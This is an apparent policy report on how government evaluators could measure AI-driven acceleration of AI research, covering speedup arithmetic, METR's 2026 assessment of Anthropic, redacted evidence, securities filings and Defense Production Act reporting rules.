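# Mandatory reporting duties as evidence for government evaluators of AI-driven research speedups

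## What an evaluator needs to see to measure a research speedup

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work on their own, write code, launch experiments and sort through the results, which may speed up AI research. The AI-driven research speedup is how much faster AI research moves than it would with the same staff and computing power but no AI systems. A large speedup would bring both the benefits and the dangerous abilities of AI sooner, and would leave governments less time to react to them.

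Some governments already require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to them. The United States did so under Executive Order 14110 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and the European Union have reporting requirements in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Whether any of these reports would let a government's technical staff measure a research speedup depends first on what that measurement requires.

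### Why the evidence sits inside companies

AI research involves more than programming. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and a company can hand over a little or a lot of each stage to AI. Almost none of this is visible from outside. Outsiders can run standard tests on a released model, but the scores don't show how the company's researchers use it. Anthropic makes the same point about its Claude models in *When AI builds itself*, saying that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from within the companies.

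Evaluators may also lack access to the model that is speeding up the research. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, a model they were already using and which the company did not then intend to offer to the general public. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, described the published result in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* as close to the only direct public evidence of how much the model accelerated work there. Evaluators who wait for a model's release will measure the speedup late, or never if the model isn't released.

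### Three things "faster" can mean

A claim that AI makes researchers five times faster could refer to a single task, a researcher's total output, or how quickly the company's models improve. These speedups differ a lot.

Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes coding 5 times faster, which is the task speedup. Coding now takes 0.4/5 = 0.08 of the original total time, and the other 60% of the work takes as long as before. The same work needs 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68 of the time, so the researcher's output rises to 1/0.68, or about 1.47 times its previous level. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the resulting ceiling of 1/(1 − *p*), which in this example is about 1.67, even if coding took no time.

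Waiting reduces the speedup further. If the project in the example takes ten weeks, four of them coding, it shrinks to 6.8 weeks. If the researcher must also wait five weeks for experiments to finish on a crowded computing cluster, and can do nothing useful meanwhile, the project goes from 15 weeks to 11.8, and the speedup drops to about 1.27x.

There is a complication in the other direction. Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, when in practice somebody who can suddenly code five times faster will probably do more things that need code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their effects), handles this with a standard formula from economics. Researcher output rises by

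*U* = [*β g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1)),

where *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI, *g* is the coding speedup, and *σ* measures how well extra code can stand in for other research work. With *σ* = 0 it cannot stand in at all, and the formula turns back into Amdahl's law and 1.47. As *σ* approaches 1 the formula becomes *g*^*β*, which for the same example gives 5^0.4, or about 1.9. So identical coding speedups can mean quite different researcher speedups, and the way to tell which is right is to look at how researchers divide their time before and after, which only the company knows.

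Kwa applied this to Anthropic's report that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If half of a researcher's time previously went to coding, the estimated researcher speedup is about 2.8, and it barely changes across plausible values of *σ*. However, AI tends to write more lines for the same job, and a rough correction for that lowers the estimate to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's own central guess is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the modelling.

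The last step is to convert the researcher speedup into a speedup in overall progress. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI coding agents don't supply. Redwood Research's rough rule is that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With computing power fixed, a researcher speedup of 1.47 therefore speeds up research as a whole by 1.47^0.55, or about 1.24. Redwood also guesses that better methods account for only two thirds of the improvement in models. The rest comes from bigger training runs, which this calculation assumes AI assistance does not speed up. The overall speedup is then 2/3 × 1.24 + 1/3, or about 1.16, so a fivefold gain on the task becomes a 16% gain in overall progress. Redwood is not sure of its exponents, and the alternatives it finds somewhat plausible give overall speedups from 1.08 to 1.21.

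This arithmetic matters because companies set their own thresholds in these terms. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace of progress. With Redwood's constants, overall progress doubles when researchers work about 5.3 times faster. Kwa uses the same exponents but leaves out the bigger training runs, and gets 3.5 times. Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview put the requirement at roughly ten times the productivity gain Anthropic had observed. Redwood doubts this because, if the observed gain really was around 4x, the requirement would be a researcher speedup of about 40x.

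### What each kind of evidence can show

Model test scores are the easiest evidence to get, but they are also the least direct evidence of a research speedup. Anthropic asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The task has a fixed goal and an automatic score. Chan and colleagues treat such results as an early warning that automation is getting nearer, but they do not think the scores can show how near, because real research has vague aims and messy feedback.

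Controlled trials can show whether AI causes a speedup. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. According to the paper's abstract, as reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

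A follow-up from August 2025 had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that developers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error running from 38% less to 9% more, but said that the data were unreliable. Many developers would no longer take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said that they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The missing developers and tasks were those with the most to gain from AI, so the measured effect is probably too low. A trial inside an AI company could face the same problem. Even when a trial of this kind works, it measures the speedup on tasks, not the change in a researcher's whole output or the company's.

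Surveys of staff are cheap and cover more people. In Anthropic's poll, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let people produce about 4 times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood's low-confidence best guess was about 1.55, and part of the gap may come from the wording. "Four times as productive" could mean that AI is worth as much as everyone working four times faster, that it is worth as much as having four times as many staff, or that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. These are different quantities, and Redwood considers the extra staff worth much less than the extra speed. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged it to be little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own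 experience of how badly calibrated such answers are.

Logs of AI agents' work are harder to dispute, but not beyond it. They can show how much of each research stage the agents carry out and how often a human has to step in. On the most open-ended tasks in Anthropic's logs, the success rate of Claude's coding sessions reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also picked 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. That selection favours the models, and a Claude model did the judging in both cases. An evaluator would need the logs, not just the percentages, to judge a sample independently.

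The division of computing power is perhaps the most informative record a company keeps, since it has to plan and pay for every hour. Chan and colleagues want companies to break it down between training runs, experiments, serving customers and internal agents. If the part going to internal agents grows much faster than the part serving customers, AI is probably taking over research work and the company isn't merely getting bigger. Public data on this barely exist. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for what AI companies spend on running models for their own research and entered "No data available" in their table. They did find one remark by OpenAI, from July 2026, that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share. It must have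 been 1% or less, since a share cannot exceed 100%, but the final share could have been 2% or 60%, which would mean very different levels of reliance on agents.

The pace of algorithmic improvement comes closest to measuring overall progress. It is usually measured by how much the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls each year. Outside estimates gathered by Cunningham and colleagues range from about 3-fold a year, counting only the first and largest phase of training, to 10-fold for the whole process. These estimates are less reliable for recent models because companies have become secretive about training runs. A faster pace could also come from more researchers or more experiments and have little to do with AI help, so an evaluator needs staffing records too. Headcount at the leading companies has been growing 2- to 3-fold a year, and an evaluator has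 to adjust for that growth before crediting AI with any speedup. Headcount alone is a poor gauge of automation, because it may well rise for as long as human judgement is the bottleneck and fall only late in the process.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when better models would speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. For this to happen, the product of three numbers must exceed 1: the return on research effort, the rise in effort from a more capable model, and the rise in capability from better algorithms. They estimate the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for model ability, must raise research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5). Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%, and rising. But estimating the return on research effort requires the growth of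 staff, experiments and internal agents, each weighted by its share of spending. Companies keep those shares secret, so Cunningham and colleagues, as outsiders, had to assume that total effort triples every year, whereas an evaluator with a company's accounts would not.

No single item on the list is enough. METR used a combination of them for its November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But companies publish the weaker evidence and keep the stronger evidence private. Chan and colleagues rate test scores and staff surveys as having low commercial sensitivity and the division of computing power as highly sensitive, which is one reason they and others have proposed confidential reports to governments.

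### Evaluators, access and duties

An evaluator here is a body with the technical staff to test AI models and judge evidence about them. In the United States, that is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The European Union has the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which is also a regulator because it supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. METR is not a government body, but it lists a partnership with the British institute and technical assistance to the AI Office among its work.

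Evaluators can learn different things from voluntary testing access and mandatory reporting. Under voluntary testing access, a developer agrees to let the evaluator test a model directly, often before release. The developer chooses the model and the terms, and can refuse access next time. This testing mostly produces test scores, and doesn't reveal the developer's staffing records or computing budget.

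A reporting duty legally requires a developer to hand over set information at set times, which could in principle include the internal records that testing misses. But the company writes the report, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company afraid of government intervention might understate how much it has automated. Voluntary publication has the same weakness and carries no consequences. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published figures on staff productivity and on AI's role in its development work, without proposing any level at which they would trigger limits.

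### The five tests

Five tests decide whether a given duty would produce something an evaluator could use.

- Coverage: does the duty include unreleased models? A company's own researchers get the strongest models first, so a duty that begins at release misses the period when a speedup would first appear.
- Content: does it ask about AI's role in research? A developer can report fully on the risk of biological weapons or cyberattacks without giving away anything about how its own research is going.
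- Timing: how soon, and how often, does the information arrive? By Kwa's account, code output per person at Anthropic went from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, and an annual report could have missed the whole climb.
- Recipient: can a technical evaluator read it? Someone has to know that 8 times the code is not 8 times the research, and an office without that expertise may file the number or panic at it.
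- Follow-up: can the government demand more, or check what it received? Most of these figures depend on definitions the company chose, and a reader who cannot ask about them is stuck with the company's own interpretation.

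## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the company's securities filing

In the autumn of 2026, one developer, Anthropic, let METR staff examine internal records of this kind. They worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November as the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Neither disclosure resulted from a reporting duty written for AI.

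### How METR got access

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its own models. It found that the report's evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had not addressed the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully, and its staff had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported it. It asked Anthropic to report indicators that would give earlier warning.

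METR's usual work for Anthropic is much narrower than the autumn project. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed it off. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was building the model. Tests of a finished model are weak evidence on the second question, which is about how people worked over the preceding months.

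For the autumn assessment METR got the records themselves. The passage of its report that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes lists the following:

- metrics on pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) and on reinforcement learning (a later phase in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success)
- training compute in each domain
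- benchmark scores for internal models
- Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup
- forecasts of a future model's metrics

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also saw data on headcount and AI usage and interviewed about fifteen staff. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

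METR received most of what an evaluator would ask for but, as Lorica points out, it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It could see the scores of unreleased models, but it relied on Anthropic's staff for much of what it knew about those models.

### How METR reached its estimate

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index uses a statistical method from exam scoring to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Anthropic's version includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Pooling many tests helps because a single test can't register further improvement once models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had saturated in this way by August,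 as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's AECI scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

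Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the public version of the index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time models trained to reason at length appeared. METR's baseline begins a month earlier, so nearly all of it falls in the faster period. The doubling at Anthropic therefore comes on top of an earlier near-doubling across the field, and a baseline starting in 2022 would probably have given a larger ratio.

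When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent climb look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the rivals' scores are less reliable. Deciding between these explanations would probably also require the rivals' internal data.

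By Mowshowitz's account, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card (the technical document that accompanies a model), to about 1.9. He adds that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

### How much of the acceleration METR credits to AI

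A faster rise in scores doesn't show that AI caused it, because faster growth in computing power could have the same effect. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures and was confident that compute growth did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It thought other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

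In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase from the old pace to 1.9 times that pace gives about the same result, 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates how much AI must have sped up researchers' labour if it has doubled the pace of overall progress. She uses the same kind of conversion as Redwood Research, in reverse, but gives people and experiments equal weight. Methods would then have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires a labour speedup equal to the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She also assumes that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so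 the labour speedup must keep growing to maintain the new pace. She puts it at perhaps 10 times after several months.

Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. The match is only a loose check, because her figure depends heavily on the assumption that people and experiments matter equally, and METR has had doubts about staff estimates before. Her figure is also far above the 1.55 that Redwood Research guessed for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, so either the researchers' speedup rose very quickly during 2026 or at least one of these estimates is badly off. Forecasts made without inside data were also low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the more closely followed researchers on this question, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

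All of METR's headline figures concern well-specified tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so performance on them may be improving faster than on others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises results that METR published two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, on work that needs more judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to work on remains the hard part of research, the index could keep rising at double speed while models' ability to make that choice improves more slowly. METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

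### What Anthropic redacted

The project's terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions freely, so Anthropic could not use redactions to hide them. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

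Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason and probably a sincere one. Records of which experiments succeeded, or of how a company divides its computing power, would help a competitor a lot, and this would speed up the race that the redactions are supposed to restrain. The same reason is much weaker as an argument against showing the records to a government evaluator in confidence.

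The public version shows how METR got 1.9, but not why METR thinks AI is responsible for most of it. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted those reasons, and Mowshowitz reports that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted too. The redactions therefore most affect the causal claim, which is needed to treat 1.9 as a measurement of AI-driven speedup. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was free to publish.

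That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. A government evaluator with the full file might not get a narrower range than 1.3 to 3, but it could judge the attribution to AI for itself, which nobody outside METR and Anthropic can currently do.

### The August risk report in two versions

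METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its second publication of 5 November, shows how much can be lost between a company's private draft and its public account. In the risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems and that AI was making its research significantly faster, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported at the time. Anthropic said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2".

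METR had the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold acceleration, and it thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

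Anthropic's public sentence was technically defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company leaned towards a lower figure. But readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher than 2. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings.

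If a reporting duty only requires a developer to state whether it has passed a threshold, the developer can answer truthfully and still leave out nearly everything an evaluator needs. Anthropic could have given the estimate, its range and the indicators behind it in one more paragraph.

### Anthropic's threshold

The threshold comes from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, to meet the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress in capabilities to run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

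Nearly every part of that wording leaves room for judgement. METR's central figure for the overall pace is 1.9, close to the threshold of 2, while the share it credits to AI is about 1.7, clearly below it. Anthropic had roughly met the threshold by October if the policy requires only that overall progress double and that AI be a plausible cause, but it was still some way short if AI alone must account for the doubling. Cotra reads the policy the first way and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company must also decide which earlier period was the fastest "sustained" one. Because "expect" counts as much as "observe", it can meet the threshold without any measurement that shows a doubling, and this proved decisive.

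### The securities filing

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Anthropic published its S-1 in late October and amended it twice in the next two weeks. The first amendment, on 2 November, added that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI significantly accelerating research and development, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Yang (2026) adds in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that Anthropic had not yet found that any current model met the threshold and was still assessing the data. Anthropic also told investors that it had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight.

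On 10 November, the second amendment replaced "may" with a decision that Anthropic had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall pace "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two statements are compatible, since the system card covers one model while the filing concerns the expected course of Anthropic's research.

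Anthropic has not publicly explained the change of wording, but securities law gives a good reason for it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that misstates a material fact or omits a required one, and the company has almost no defence, even if the mistake was honest. The Supreme Court counts a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. For uncertain events, courts weigh how likely the event is and how much it would matter. A threshold that could force a company to slow down or change how it builds its main product fairly easily counts as material, even as a forecast.

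A company can also be sued for describing a risk as a mere possibility after it has come true. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a suit against Alphabet on roughly that ground, because the company had warned investors about software flaws in general when it had already found one. Once Anthropic had decided that it was over the threshold, leaving the phrase "may imminently meet" in the document would have created a similar legal risk.

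The obligations loosen once the shares start trading. A listed company must file an annual report (Form 10-K) and interim reports (Form 10-Q), which have long been quarterly, and these must update the list of risks when something material changes. It must also file a current report (Form 8-K), usually within four business days, when an event on a fixed list occurs. The list includes bankruptcy, a change of auditor and a material cybersecurity incident, but not a research speedup or the crossing of a safety threshold, though a company may choose to report either as an "other event". American law doesn't generally require a listed company to reveal every material fact as soon as it learns of it. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach the part of the anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, though half-truths still can. Because Anthropic has raised the subject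 of its threshold, it must keep what it tells investors from becoming misleading, but it doesn't have to tell them much.

### Why an investor disclosure is a poor technical record

The 10 November statement is public, and its main strength is that a falsehood in it could cost Anthropic a great deal of money. But it is close to useless as a measurement, because Anthropic gave no figure for the acceleration, no baseline and no account of the evidence. An evaluator can't tell from it whether the company expects a factor of 2.1 or 5. SEC staff check whether a filing gives investors what the rules require, but they have no remit to test whether an AI company has measured its own research pace correctly.

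Investors also want different things from this information. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the original filing was mostly boilerplate and played down the dangers of AI. He also thought it presented AI-driven self-improvement as the core of the business plan and warned that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. To shareholders, a research speedup is partly a risk and partly the reason to buy the stock. A company writing for shareholders has no particular reason to explain its confidence intervals.

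Whether the government learns of a speedup through securities filings also depends on how a company raises money. A developer that never sells securities to the public does not have to make these filings. A developer inside a much larger listed company might double the pace of its AI research without lawyers judging the change material to the parent's shareholders, at least for a while.

### What METR could do and a government could not

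Of the five tests, METR's assessment does best on content and coverage. It asked directly about AI's role in research and included data on unreleased models, which changed the estimate. METR used benchmark scores to estimate the size of the acceleration and compute records to rule out the most obvious alternative explanation. Headcount data similarly helped rule out the possibility that Anthropic had simply hired faster. Staff interviews presumably helped METR interpret this evidence, though they would have been the weakest evidence on their own. Forecasts for a future model deserve more attention than they have received, because Anthropic eventually declared its threshold crossed based on that type of expectation.

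The assessment was weaker on timing. METR published quickly, a week after fieldwork ended on 29 October, but the project looked back over a year. METR judged it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July, nearly four months before anyone outside was told. This was also a single study, and METR has no right to conduct another.

METR, unlike the SEC, is a technically capable reader, but it is a private nonprofit that depends on donations. It can't compel a developer to disclose anything or penalise one for providing misleading material. To get access, it had to accept Anthropic's right to redact. Its staff could ask follow-up questions for eleven weeks, as long as Anthropic was willing to answer them. The arrangement did not give CAISI or any other government body a copy of the full report, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite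 this kind of review.

Anthropic deserves some credit for sending one. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of Anthropic's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Embedding them would fix the problem of the one-off study and much of the problem of limited access. The arrangement would still be Anthropic's decision, and Anthropic expects its figures to shift if the industry agrees to slow down.

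Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's blunter proposal that Congress subpoena the unredacted report and whatever else Anthropic knows. A subpoena would get past the redactions, but a congressional committee is not a technical evaluator, and it can only request a document it knows exists. Congress knows about this report only because Anthropic gave METR access.

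## Defense Production Act reporting under Executive Order 14110

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to mobilise industry for war, gives the President wide powers to collect information from American businesses without new legislation. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used these powers to collect information from AI developers. The scheme lasted less than a year and never got past a pilot survey and a proposed rule, but its legal authority was much stronger than anything METR had, and a president could still use it.

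### How a defence law came to cover AI

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the President obtain information from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", when he considers it necessary for administering the Act. He may also require people to keep records and file reports, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress added in 2003 that this power includes collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The President must issue regulations ensuring that the government defines the scope and purpose of an investigation before it uses the power.

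Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS, better known for export controls, uses it to survey whole industries. Under BIS rules, a company must answer a survey it receives, even if it has signed confidentiality agreements with customers or suppliers. If it refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

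President Biden brought AI into this system on 30 October 2023 by signing Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2(a) told the Commerce Secretary to collect information from developers of "dual-use foundation models" and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines dual-use foundation models as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The list is open-ended but does not include speeding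 up AI research.

BIS also had to connect these models with "national defense", the subject of the Act. The Act defines the term broadly, covering military and energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity". BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most powerful models to stay competitive. It concluded that the government had to know who was building such models, how reliable they were, how well their owners protected them, and what an enemy could do with them.

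### The pilot survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. BIS later described the survey only as collecting the information that section 4.2(a) called for, and referred to it as a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

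On 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have turned the survey into regular reporting. Either of two activities would trigger the duty to notify BIS:

- conducting a training run that uses more than 10^26 computing operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that can theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with machines linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second

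BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a threshold of 10^23 operations.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company emails BIS a notice of activities above either threshold, including those it plans for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| The company answers the questions that BIS then sends | 30 days |
| The company resubmits any answer that BIS finds incomplete | 14 days, repeated until complete |
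| The company answers further questions that clarify its answers | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| A company with no further activities above the thresholds confirms this | Every quarter, for seven quarters |

A company that decided in March to start a large training run in September would have had to disclose it by 15 April, because the notice due that day covered everything planned up to 15 October.

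BIS's follow-up questions had to cover four topics. The first was the company's training plans and how it secured the training process. The second was who owned and held the model weights (the parameters, which are enough to run a copy of the model) and how the company protected them. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour and flaws. These included results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and on self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself and spread. The fourth was "other information" about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns.

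### Which activities the triggers caught

A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs don't reach that theoretical maximum speed, and at 40% of it the same run would take about 29 days. Anyone who had to report a cluster could therefore cross the training threshold within a few weeks, so BIS would know where the next large runs could happen even if a company had not yet planned one.

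The rule does well on the coverage test. The duty to notify began when a company planned to train a model, so BIS would have heard about models long before their release, and about models the company never meant to release. The definition of training also included later phases such as reinforcement learning. If the training run for Mythos Preview exceeded 10^26 operations, as seems likely, Anthropic would have had to notify BIS before the model existed.

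A trigger based on training misses the computing power that a company uses to run its finished models. A cluster just large enough to require reporting, working at full speed, performs about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day quarter, nearly eight times the training threshold. A company that had already reported the cluster could use all of those operations to run AI agents that write code and analyse experiments, without triggering another notice. The operations would count if the same agents were being trained by reinforcement learning. Many of a company's experiments would also be too small to count, although a research speedup would show up in them.

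In practice, a leading developer would nearly always have had a large run under way or planned, so the trigger would have identified the right companies. BIS would then have had to ask about the rest of their computing power. The cluster reports would have given only the total, but BIS could have used them to build a rougher, industry-wide version of the record METR needed to show that growth in Anthropic's training compute didn't explain the faster progress. A developer that rented its clusters might not have had to report them, because the cloud provider possessed them, so BIS would have had to match one company's reports with another's.

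### No question about AI's role in research

None of the three specific topics covered AI's role in research. A company could have described its training plans, security and red-team results in full without revealing whether AI wrote 5% or 95% of its code. The self-replication results are the most relevant, because a model that can set itself up on new machines has some of the skills an AI research agent needs. But these test scores for a finished model don't show how the company's staff use it.

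The "other information" clause could have filled the gap. A sharp acceleration in AI research is fairly easy to describe as an activity or risk that raises national security concerns, particularly for BIS, which justified its rule by the need to know what American industry could build and what an enemy could do with it. The rule also let BIS go beyond the listed topics, since its questions "must address, but may not be limited to" them. BIS could have asked how each company divided its computing power among training, experiments, customers and internal agents, and would have had a decent legal argument for requiring an answer.

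An evaluator of research speedups needs staffing and spending records, and BIS's ordinary industrial surveys come close to collecting them. According to the Federal Register notice, most of these surveys include questions on employment, financial performance, investment, and research and development, so a shipbuilder or chip supplier may already have to provide such records. BIS intended to collect the AI reports under its existing clearance for industrial surveys, but the listed AI topics include neither headcount nor research spending.

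The reporting scheme fails on content as BIS wrote it. It might have passed with a different questionnaire, but only if someone at BIS had known what to ask.

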